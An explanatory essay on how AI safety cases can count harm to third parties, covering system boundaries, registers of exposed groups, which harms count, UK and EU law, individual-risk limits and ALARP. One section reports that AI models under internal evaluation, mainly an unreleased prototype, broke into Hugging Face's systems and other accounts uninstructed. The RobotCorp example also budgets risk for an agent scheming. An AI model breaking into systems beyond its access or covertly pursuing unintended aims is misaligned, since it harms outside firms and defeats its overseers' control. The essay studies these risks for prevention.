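# Counting third parties in an AI safety case

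## What a safety case covers and who counts as a third party

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, chemical works and railways have written them for decades, and AI developers have more recently begun to adapt the idea. Most of the AI work focuses on dangerous capabilities, such as helping people build weapons. But AI systems now send messages, place orders, drive cars and run commands on computers, and many of the people they can hurt never chose to use them. A safety case can also count harm to those people. Older industries have criteria for risk to outsiders, some of them numerical, but it is hard to work out how far those criteria apply to AI.

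### How the argument works

The top claim of a safety case for a chemical works that stores chlorine might be that the site is safe enough to run for the next ten years. Nobody can test that directly, so the operator breaks it into smaller claims: the tanks rarely leak; if one does leak, the valves close within a minute; if gas escapes anyway, too little reaches the nearest houses to kill anyone. The operator supports the first claim with inspection records, the second with test logs, and the third with a model of how gas drifts in the wind. The argument is the reasoning for why the smaller claims, if true, establish the top claim, and why the evidence is good enough to believe them.

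In a safety case, whoever wants to run the system has to show that it is safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. They trace the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where firms used to assure safety by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail now use them to decide whether to license a facility or an operator.

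The use of safety cases has spread, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they are effective. Practitioners mostly believe they are. Safety engineers call a case written only to get a signature "paper safety".

### The four components of an AI safety case

Buhl and colleagues divided a safety case for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They also sketched an example safety case, which is useful for identifying outsiders.

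The scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, it covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use, while an AI assistant monitors for breaches of the usage policy. The case expires, and the developer must write a new one, once improvements after release exceed a set margin. Time limits and excluded uses are also part of the scope. Because this scope does not specify people, a case that deals with third parties needs a wider one, covering the conditions, uses, people and harms for which the developer claims the case holds.

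The objectives in a safety case define "safe enough". In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This objective includes outsiders implicitly, since it counts every death in such an event, but it leaves out most of the ways an outsider could die. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars killed 30 pedestrians a year, one at a time. No single event would come near 1,000 deaths, so the fleet could comfortably meet the objective. Buhl and colleagues deliberately considered only catastrophes, because the developers' own safety frameworks did the same. They also mention the usual objective for driverless cars, which is to be at least as safe as a human driver.

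Arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted them into four kinds in *Safety Cases*. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that safeguards would stop it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause one but reliably won't. A deference argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers. Buhl and colleagues expected early AI cases to rely on inability arguments. In a footnote they add that a case may also need arguments that are not closely tied to capability, for example about the "diffuse effects of widespread use". Much of the harm to third parties is diffuse in this way.

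Evidence in a safety case can be test results, mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgement or records of plans and procedures. Tests of a model can't fully show how much it would harm third parties, because the harm depends partly on the third parties themselves, such as how well a firm defends its server or how many calls a control room can take in an hour.

### Two questions inside the word "boundary"

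People who draft safety cases use the phrase "drawing the boundary" for two different questions: which parts of the world the case assures, and whose harm counts.

The engineering term "system boundary" concerns which parts count as the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes it as a border on a big causal diagram, with the system inside and the environment outside. The system is usually the parts the designer controls. If the designer draws the boundary too narrowly, the safety case omits risks from things the designer is responsible for. If the boundary is too wide, the designer has to answer for risks that no designer could control.

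For AI, Clymer and colleagues put the models inside the system boundary, along with the ordinary software around them and people such as the contractors who review flagged outputs. They put users, online services and physical infrastructure outside it. Nobody concludes that harm to users doesn't matter, so being outside the boundary cannot be a reason to ignore harm to anyone else. The same applies to the chlorine works. The houses downwind are not part of the plant, and the safety case takes their position as given, but the people living in them are a large part of the reason for writing it.

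Confusing what a safety case covers with whose harm it counts can lead a reviewer to overlook harm. For example, a drafter might write that other companies' websites are outside the system boundary, correctly meaning that the developer cannot vouch for how they work. A reviewer might then conclude that the developer need not consider damage to those websites. Listing the components the case assures separately from the people and organisations whose harm it counts reduces this risk. If the case relies on an assumption about the outside world, such as that a website will block an agent that sends too many requests, the developer has to justify it like any other claim.

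### Third parties

A third party is anyone a system can harm who is not its developer, operator or user. AI researchers, including Buhl and colleagues, also use the phrase for an outside auditor, so readers of safety cases need to check which meaning is intended.

A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi is the clearest example of a third party. One company built and runs the taxi, a passenger ordered it, and the pedestrian was only crossing the road. The pedestrian is a third party even if they ride in the same taxis on other days, because the label depends on a person's role in the accident.

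Firms can be third parties too. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending, buying, booking or driving, rather than only producing text for its user. While working for one person, an agent may delete data on an outside firm's server or run up a bill there.

AI systems can also overload public services. Thousands of home assistants might call the fire brigade whenever a smoke sensor gives a high reading. Each call might be reasonable on its own, but together they could make the control room late in answering a real fire, even though no assistant has malfunctioned. The fire brigade and the family in the burning house are both third parties here.

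Engineers have two basic measures of risk to such people. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills a particular exposed person. Societal risk relates how often accidents happen to how many people each one harms, and engineers plot it as an F-N curve. Both measures suit the pedestrian better than the firm, because the firm can lose data and money but cannot die. People in the field disagree about whether safety work should cover such losses at all.

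### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a firm that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was harmed in this way in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal evaluation compromised its systems. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models also got into four accounts on four other services as part of the same incident. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI later found that the prototype, which it had never meant to release, was the main actor, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

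OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It tightened the controls on its research infrastructure, which slowed research, and investigated the breach together with Hugging Face. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser, and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. In August it disclosed a two-week stop to some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as one of two developments that had made the growing risk clear. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

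A safety case limited to users would have missed this incident, because Hugging Face was not using the models in that evaluation. A case limited to deployment would have missed it too, since OpenAI had not released the main model. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, an argument that relied on deployment safeguards would not have applied, because OpenAI ran the evaluation with them switched off. Looking for bad intentions in whoever gave the instructions would not have helped either. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. The damage was to computer systems, far from the 1,000 deaths in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

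OpenAI's own rules had roughly this scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk assessment to externally deployed models. It extends to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. That exception might have covered the prototype for evading control, but the exposure of another company would have been incidental.

Critics objected to deployment-only cases before the incident. In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues complained that AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model misbehaves in tests. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise places some of the new risks in the development stage.

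Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects reviewers to fall back on unprincipled judgement and companies to carry on with a stamp of approval. If that is right, adding claims about outsiders could just add claims that nobody can support. The objection seems weaker for everyday harm than for catastrophe, because minor collisions and unwanted server traffic happen often enough that a developer can count them and check a prediction about them within months.

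### What OpenAI's safety documents ask for

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's recent documents are more useful here because they came after the incident. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It still describes full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star". The proposal moves the safety argument from release back to training, the stage at which a case would have had to apply to cover the July prototype.

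卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account, that OpenAI's guidelines require documentation of alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the documentation and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. Outsiders appear in the rules for when something has gone wrong, which require the company to notify affected third parties as soon as possible.

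OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, covers a model's research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. After release, it relies more on the model's alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and investigations of misuse.

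Much of this protects outsiders in practice. A model that stays in its sandbox cannot break into anyone's server, and the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would mostly be people who had never used the model. But neither press account describes a requirement for a team to show separately that harm to outsiders will stay below a stated level. The protection depends on claims about the model and its containment. A reviewer who accepts those claims still has no estimate of who would be hurt if the containment failed, or how badly.

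## Listing who is exposed and deciding which harms to include

A safety case that counts third parties first needs a register of them, with one row for each group the system can harm and a note of how the harm would reach that group. Deciding which of those harms belong in the case is a separate step, and people who work on AI safety disagree about it. If the drafter makes the register first, it will still list any group the drafter later leaves out of the case, along with the reason.

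### Building the register

Listing who is exposed is easier when the drafter starts with the system's actions rather than with kinds of people. A drafter who starts by naming stakeholders will probably list customers, staff and "society", and overlook people such as cleaners.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes draft parts of a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories and biology labs, and wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Its safety requirements name its own employees and its customers' employees as the two groups to protect from physical harm.

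Tracing the agent's actions produces a longer list. The agent writes code that moves a robot arm, and the arm can hit whoever is standing next to it. That will usually be the customer's employee, but it could be an agency cleaner or a visiting inspector. In a lab, a robot that drops a sample might endanger people outside the building. If the agent downloads software packages, its requests also reach servers run by other firms. Of all these, only the customer's employee works for RobotCorp or one of its customers.

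The next step is to record how each group stands in relation to the risk. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people into three roles: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several roles, and the analyst looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. Hermansson and Hansson (2007) had earlier proposed a model with the same three parties. With bystanders, the combination to look for is exposure without any benefit or any say. Four questions bring it out: did the group consent, does it benefit, can it avoid the exposure, and can it complain? For RobotCorp, part of the register might look like this:

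| Group | How the agent reaches them | Consented? | Benefits? | Can avoid it? | Can complain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's factory workers | The robot runs the agent's code | To the job, perhaps not to AI-written code | Possibly, if the work gets easier | Only by changing jobs | Yes, to their employer |
| Agency cleaners and visitors | The same robot | No | No | Partly, if someone warns them | With difficulty, as they may not know who made the robot |
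| People living near a customer's lab | The robot mishandles a sample | No | Barely | No | Only once they learn of the leak |
| Firms whose servers the agent contacts | Requests over the internet | To ordinary use only | No | By blocking the agent | Only if they can trace it |

The answers affect what the safety case can argue. If people cannot avoid the robot, the drafter cannot assume they will keep away from it. If they cannot complain, a low number of complaints is poor evidence that they are safe. For example, RobotCorp would hear quickly about an injured factory worker but might never hear from the owner of an overloaded server.

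The register also shows whom to consult. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) argues that judging whether a risk is acceptable requires asking "to whom". Habli wants affected people to take part in the decision, directly or through representatives they trust, such as a regulator.

Some exposed groups are easy to miss at first. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) discusses Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients by telephone. An earlier study of Dora in Britain's National Health Service warned that if it handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out faster. Exhausted clinicians make more errors, so the harm could spread to patients who have never spoken to Dora. A drafter who listed only the people Dora telephones would miss both the clinicians and these other patients, but could find them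 by asking whose work, waiting time or costs change when the system does its job well. The definition of stakeholders in *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) includes both groups because it covers people affected by how others use a system.

At the end, a drafter can check the rows against a ready-made list of roles. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) lists end users, data owners, data labellers, "data subjects" and "model subjects" (roughly, the people whose data a model uses and the people it makes judgements about), among others. The list has no obvious place for a firm whose server an agent overloads, but Khlaaf offers it as a baseline for others to extend. A separate list covers characteristics such as age, disability and language, because most of the harms researchers have identified fall disproportionately on protected groups.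 A drafter can use this second list to split rows. For example, if RobotCorp's sensors detect a standing adult more reliably than someone in a wheelchair, the two need separate rows.

### Which harms count

A register built this way will contain injuries, lost data, stress and perhaps unfair treatment, only some of which engineers have traditionally counted as safety harms. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the definition in safety science, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the meaning of "safety" has since widened in two directions. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way ideas about harm expand over time.

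Horizontal creep adds new kinds of harm. In AI, Fearnley and Habli point to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or the erosion of democratic institutions, and to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Vertical creep adds milder forms of familiar harms, such as low mood or anxiety where engineers once counted only trauma and other severe psychological injury. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives a definition broad enough to cover physical, psychological and systemic harm to individuals, society and ecosystems.

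Fearnley and Habli see an advantage for safety cases in the widening meaning of "safety", because a developer who can no longer rely on a shared meaning of "safe" has to spell out which harms the case addresses and for whom. The danger is that if everything becomes a safety issue, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall.

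In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley and colleagues, most of them at the University of York, propose adding psychological harm to the traditional list and leaving systemic harm out. They define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress. A chatbot that upsets people isn't necessarily unsafe under this definition, because a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable. They cite Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological", as a precedent.

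They also show that an existing method, the bow-tie diagram, can handle psychological harm. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds the controls that should interrupt each path. In their example, the event is abusive output from a chatbot, one cause is poor monitoring by the developer, and one consequence is distress. Adversarial testing is a preventive control on the left, and limits on how much a person can use the chatbot are a control on the right.

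Fearnley and colleagues' case against including systemic harm is mainly practical. Such harm builds up slowly and depends on politics, culture and the economy, so an engineer cannot reliably identify it, estimate its likelihood or judge whether the risk is acceptable. Tests of a model's outputs will not reveal it either. They also worry about overload, and quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. They still consider systemic harms important, but assign them to "ethical AI", a wider category that includes safe AI.

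The practical argument is strong for harms such as the erosion of democratic norms, where nobody could say what one product contributed. It is weaker for some of Fearnley and colleagues' other examples, such as racial bias in access to healthcare. If one system decides who gets an appointment, its owner can test its outputs by comparing refusal rates between groups. They could reply that a refusal rate doesn't tell an engineer how much inequality is acceptable, but engineers don't decide alone how much physical risk is acceptable either.

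The paper counts AI systems that led to wrongful arrests and false accusations of debt because the victims probably suffered distress. Drawing the line there has the odd result that the safety case includes the distress of a wrongful arrest but not the days in a cell. There is also a gap for third parties, because nearly all the paper's evidence on psychological harm concerns users of chatbots and social media. Dora's clinicians are the main exception.

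In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a broader view, that AI safety is the work of preventing or reducing harm from AI, and they find versions of it throughout the field. A drafter who adopted this view would have no reason in principle to exclude systemic harm, but would still need evidence for each claim, so the practical objection would remain.

Khlaaf is concerned with how the harm comes about. Many AI developers treat safety as alignment, meaning that the system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Khlaaf replies that a system which does what people want has only met its requirements. In safety engineering, the analyst asks how a system could harm others when it works exactly as its designers intended, and then how it could harm them if it fails. Dora causes the first kind of harm. It takes the easy cases, as designed, which makes the clinicians'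 workload harder.

A defender of alignment could answer that Dora should be aligned with everyone's wants, so a properly aligned Dora would take the clinicians into account. Khlaaf responds that developers need a separate risk assessment however good their intentions, because complex systems used at large scale cause harms that nobody put in the specification. A developer probably could not take the clinicians into account without first finding out that Dora affects them.

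A harder objection is that almost every useful product harms somebody by working as intended. A cheaper shop, for example, takes customers from a more expensive one. If this kind of harm counts, a safety case for a shopping agent might have to address a rival's lost sales. Khlaaf's definition limits safety to harmful effects on things such as lives, the natural environment and monetary assets, which doesn't clearly exclude lost sales. The tests at the end of this section are one way to exclude them.

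These authors treat financial loss differently. Khlaaf includes harm to monetary assets. Fearnley and colleagues include damage to property, infrastructure and equipment, but place "economic harms" under ethical AI. If an agent wipes a firm's server, both approaches would probably count the harm. If the agent runs up a large bill, Khlaaf's approach would count it, but Fearnley and colleagues' might not. A safety case should therefore state whether it covers financial loss, and whose.

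As a compromise, Habli, who also worked on *Risk of What?*, argues that harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy deserve systematic attention whatever people call them, and belong in the safety work "where causally relevant". They are relevant, for example, when a safety measure itself unfairly restricts people's freedom. This seems the best rule for a drafter, who can then examine causes instead of arguing about the meaning of a word.

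### Writing the boundary statement

Barrett and colleagues recommend describing the system and its surroundings under three headings: what the case assures, what it treats as environment, and what is out of scope. The description should also record how the system can change while the claim is in force.

RobotCorp assures the coding agent as configured, meaning the model, the software that runs it and its permissions. It also assures the checks on the agent's code, the physical safeguards on the robots and the monitoring for attacks by the agent on other systems. The case also relies on an environment that RobotCorp does not assure, which includes the base model as Google supplies it, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, laws and regulations, and the person who makes the decision. The claim lasts three months. If RobotCorp changes the model version, the surrounding software or the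 permissions, the agent can propose code but cannot merge it until the new configuration passes the checks.

RobotCorp's main claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over the three months is below 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues give half of that allowance, 1 in 20,000, to harm from human malice. They split the rest equally, 1 in 40,000 each, between the agent's mistakes and scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues aims the company never intended. They develop only the scheming part and put malice and mistakes out of scope, assigning them to separate safety cases that they did not write. This is reasonable in a research exercise. In a real project, however, it would leave three quarters of the allowed risk to safety cases that someone still had to write, and Barrett and colleagues warn that leaving out misuse might mean the team had chosen the wrong risks to study.

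A case can leave people out less noticeably when a drafter puts something under "environment". RobotCorp's drafters correctly put the internet there. They later divide harm from scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm the agent causes by acting on RobotCorp's own systems. Suppose the agent breaks into another company's server and deletes its data. The robots' code played no part, and the server doesn't belong to RobotCorp, so neither branch covers the damage, even though each drafting step looked reasonable. The case also assumes that every harm scenario falls into exactly one branch, which this example contradicts.

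The definition of unacceptable harm does not put the company back into the analysis. RobotCorp sets the threshold at any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million, without specifying whose loss. A small firm could lose everything it owns, and the loss would still be well below $10 million.

Writing more under each environment entry fixes this. For the internet, the drafter could state that the agent can reach only an approved list of package servers, and give the evidence for it. The entry would then name the firms that run those servers, as they appear in the register, and identify the claim that limits harm to them. If no such claim exists, a reviewer can easily see that it is missing. The drafter works out how to phrase these claims and fit them into the written argument at the drafting stage.

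### What the law already requires

Section 3 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, people it does not employ "who may be affected" face no risk to their health or safety. Since October 2015, the matching duty on self-employed people has applied only to certain kinds of work. In circumstances specified by regulations, employers and self-employed people must also tell outsiders about the risks.

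The duty concerns exposure to risk, so an employer can breach it before anyone gets hurt. It covers outsiders whether or not they chose to deal with the business. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists three conditions in *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*: an employer or self-employed person with a duty, a risk to someone else's health or safety, and a link between that risk and the way the business operates. HSE considers the business's ability to control both the working conditions and the place of work very important to that link, though not always decisive.

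For RobotCorp's customers, section 3 clearly covers the agency cleaner. It protects the firm with the wiped server much less, because lost data is a risk to health or safety only if someone's health depended on it. HSE also excludes nuisances with no health effect, such as unpleasant smells, and poor workmanship that has not demonstrably compromised health or safety. Even so, HSE calls the scope of the duty "very broad" and has a policy to guide inspectors on when to enforce it. Compliance with section 3 is therefore a minimum for the physical part of the register, and the drafter has to decide what the rest should cover.

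The European Union's AI Act also protects some people who are not users. Fearnley and Habli cite its ban on certain manipulative systems as a sign that safety has widened to include psychological wellbeing. They quote the 2021 draft, which refers to causing a person "or another person physical or psychological harm". The version legislators adopted in 2024 refers instead to "significant harm" to the manipulated person, another person or a group. A drafter who relied on the older wording would get both the type of harm and the threshold wrong.

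Two other provisions of the 2024 text are relevant to the register's last column. Article 85 lets any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. That could help someone whose loan application was refused by an automated system. It would do little for a pedestrian or the cleaner, since nobody made that kind of decision about them.

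### Deciding what goes in

The register will still contain more harms than any case can address. Three tests, which draw on Habli's rule about causes and HSE's emphasis on control, help sort them.

A harm is foreseeable if a competent reviewer with the register and the record of past incidents could have named it before deployment. The system materially causes a harm if the harm would be noticeably rarer or milder without the system. A harm is within someone's control if a person or organisation could reduce it by doing something specific. This need not be the developer, but if it is another organisation, the drafter should name it and get its agreement. The rival shop's lost sales pass the first two tests and arguably the third, so the drafter also has to apply the list of harm types the case covers, which should not include ordinary competition.

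Suppose RobotCorp discovers that the agent was scheming and shuts it down, but two years later a robot already sold with faulty code injures a visitor. The safety case should include this harm, even though its claim lasted three months, because Barrett and colleagues foresaw it, the agent's code caused it, and RobotCorp can audit past releases, recall robots and build in physical limits that no software can override. One team member recorded doubts about whether an audit and recall would work at scale. RobotCorp's definition of harm already covers the whole life of its products.

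Whether to include burnout among Dora's clinicians is harder to decide. The harm is foreseeable, since researchers have warned of it in print. Causation is uncertain, because they did not measure a rise and clinicians burn out for many other reasons. A hospital could investigate by comparing workloads and sickness absence before and after it introduces Dora. It also controls the remedy, which is to leave some easy cases with the clinicians. It seems right to include the harm as a provisional claim and make the hospital responsible for that claim, since Dora's developer could not make it alone.

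Barrett and colleagues also note a harm that spreads well beyond RobotCorp. If enough companies let agents write code for dangerous machines, the practice may become normal before anyone knows whether it is safe. This harm is easy to foresee, but RobotCorp contributes little to it, and the rest of the industry would probably carry on if RobotCorp gave up its agent. The harm therefore fails the second test for a single company's case, and a regulator or trade body has more control over it. The combined contributions of many firms may still matter a great deal, but assessing them takes a different method.

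Leaving this harm out is defensible only if someone else covers it. In the RobotCorp exercise, the person describing the system left it to a colleague who was examining how the company had framed the decision, but that colleague's list of unresolved matters reads "None identified".

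## Setting a limit on the risk to any one bystander

RobotCorp's main claim limits the chance that anyone suffers unacceptable harm, but it would still allow nearly all of that risk to fall on one person, such as the cleaner who works beside the robots every night. Regulators in other industries prevent this by also limiting individual risk, which is one exposed person's yearly chance of death.

### Calculating individual risk

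TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, calculates individual risk by multiplying two numbers:

individual risk = yearly chance of an accident × chance of death if the accident happens

Suppose driverless taxis serve a district where a street sweeper works at night. If there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that a taxi hits the sweeper in a given year, and one in ten such collisions is fatal, the sweeper's individual risk of death is 1/20,000 × 1/10 = 1/200,000, or 5 in a million, per year. Slower driving would probably make collisions rarer, because the taxis would have more time to stop, and less often fatal, because the impacts would be slower.

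The result depends on whose risk the analyst calculates, because an average can hide people in much more danger. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the British regulator HSE's 2001 account of how it decides which risks are tolerable, gives the example of domestic gas. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain a year, averaged over the whole population. The risk was greater for tenants of some landlords who skipped simple safety checks, and HSE took enforcement action even though the average was very low.

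Dutch regulators calculate the risk to a hypothetical average, unprotected person who never leaves a given spot. This gives each place its own level of risk, which planners can map as contours around a chemical plant. Most AI systems have no fixed location, so a drafter has to start from people instead. The simplest way is to calculate the risk to the most exposed members of each group in the register, which here means the sweeper rather than the average resident.

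### The main limits

HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers in all but exceptional cases. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk for the benefit of society. Below 1 in a million, for both workers and the public, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for further reductions. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

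HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in farming, forestry and fishing, about 1 worker in 13,000 died in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers. The limit for the public is also loose for cars. TU Delft puts the average Dutch person's risk of dying in traffic at about 4 in 100,000 a year. If driverless cars replaced every vehicle in the Netherlands and doubled that risk, it would still be below the limit of 1 in 10,000.

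The Dutch limit for homes and schools near hazardous plants is 100 times stricter, at 1 in a million a year. According to TU Delft, a risk of 1 in 10,000 every year would reduce life expectancy by 117 days, compared with about one day at 1 in a million.

HSE uses stricter figures when a council asks whether to allow new housing near a chemical plant. It advises against most housing where a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, and does not object on safety grounds where the risk would be below 1 in a million. It is stricter here because refusing a new development costs little compared with making an existing one safer. An undeployed AI system is in a similar position, so the planning figures seem a better starting point for a safety case than 1 in 10,000.

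American rules for rocket launches, in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, limit each member of the public's risk of death or serious injury to 1 in a million per launch. The limit for staff of neighbouring operations is 1 in 100,000.

| Country | Who is exposed | Limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | Death |
| Britain | The public | 1 in 10,000 a year | Death |
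| Britain | Anyone (broadly acceptable level) | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Death |
| Netherlands | People in homes and schools near hazardous plants | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Death |
| United States | The public | 1 in 1,000,000 per launch | Death or serious injury |
| United States | Staff of neighbouring operations | 1 in 100,000 per launch | Death or serious injury |

A limit on the risk per launch allows a person's total risk to grow with the number of launches. Someone living near a spaceport with 50 launches a year could face a yearly risk of 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, without any launch breaking the rule. A safety case that limits the risk per taxi ride or per agent task has the same weakness, and an agent may carry out millions of tasks. Setting a separate limit for each cause also allows more total risk. The older launch rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allowed 1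 in a million for each hazard, so debris, toxic gas and blast could together have exposed one person to 3 in a million. The current rule counts all three towards a single limit.

The launch rule also limits the risk to property. The chance that a launch stops a "critical asset" from working must not exceed 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload such as an important satellite. The rule covers only assets that the US government has identified as critical, so it would not protect an ordinary firm. A safety case could set a similar limit for each firm in the register, for example on the yearly chance that an agent disables its servers.

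### Why bystanders get a stricter limit

People accept much larger risks when they choose them and get something in return. In the 1980s and 1990s, Dutch flood-protection advisers turned this into a formula. TU Delft gives it as:

individual risk < β × 1 in 10,000 a year

The policy factor β reflects how voluntary the activity is and how much the exposed person benefits. It is 100 for mountaineering, 10 for riding a motorcycle and 1 for driving a car. It falls to 0.1 for an involuntary activity with some benefit, such as living with a flood risk, and to 0.01 for one with no benefit, such as living near a factory or a filling station that sells liquefied gas. The limit is therefore 1 in 100 for a mountaineer and 1 in a million for the factory's neighbour, the same as the Dutch legal limit for homes.

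The street sweeper did not choose the taxis. If the sweeper gains nothing from them, β is 0.01, the limit is 1 in a million, and the risk of 5 in a million is five times too high. If cheaper taxis count as some benefit, β is 0.1, the limit rises to 10 in a million, and the same fleet passes. A developer has an incentive to find a benefit, so the case should explain who gets it. The register's last three columns, on benefit, avoidance and complaint, record most of what a reviewer would need to check.

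The formula is easier to use than to justify, and its exact multiples deserve little trust. The factors come from accident statistics, on the assumption that the risks people live with are roughly the risks society has decided to accept. But people may live with a risk because they cannot afford to move, or because nobody told them about it. Also, as the risks on the list become less voluntary, they bring less benefit, so the statistics can't show how much voluntariness and benefit each matter.

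The case for some difference is much stronger. A mountaineer can stay at home on a bad day, buy better rope or give up climbing, but a person who lives beside a factory can do very little to reduce the risk. HSE describes an "equity-based" approach that starts from each individual's unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Under this approach, if the risk is above the limit and nobody can reduce it, the activity is unacceptable however large its benefits to others.

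### ALARP and gross disproportion

In Britain, if a risk is between the limit and the broadly acceptable level, the operator must still keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The sweeper's risk of 5 in a million is in this range.

The operator starts with good practice. HSE expects recognised precautions whatever the estimated risk and however brief the exposure. A dangerous machine needs a guard even if it runs for only ten minutes a year. If good practice does not exist or does not control the risk, as is common with new technology, the operator has to look for further measures and consider each one.

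Suppose the taxi company could fit better night-vision cameras. It expects its fleet to kill 0.5 pedestrians a year, and the cameras would reduce this to 0.3. Over a ten-year life they would prevent two deaths. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £4 million, which is less than the £10 million the cameras cost.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject safety measures that cost £10 million and bring £4 million of benefit. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the company can refuse them only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test comes from a 1949 English court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed when an unsupported tunnel wall collapsed. The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of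 about 2 for low risks to the public, rising to about 10 for high ones.

With a factor of 2, the company would have to spend up to £8 million, so it could refuse the cameras. A factor of 3 would raise that limit to £12 million, and the company would have to fit them. The decision depends on a judgement about how high the risk already is, so a safety case should state its factor and the reason for it before giving the result.

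ALARP also becomes more demanding as a software product spreads. A better pedestrian detector might cost £10 million to develop whether it runs in 1,000 cars or 100,000, but it would prevent about 100 times as many deaths in the larger fleet. A developer that rejected the improvement at launch should repeat the calculation as the fleet grows.

### Causing less harm in total

An alternative rule sets no separate limits and requires only that a system cause less harm in total than whatever it replaces. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 14 people a year, 10 car occupants and 4 pedestrians. Driverless cars replace them and kill 10 people a year, 4 occupants and 6 pedestrians. Total deaths have fallen by 29%, but the risk to pedestrians has risen by 50%.

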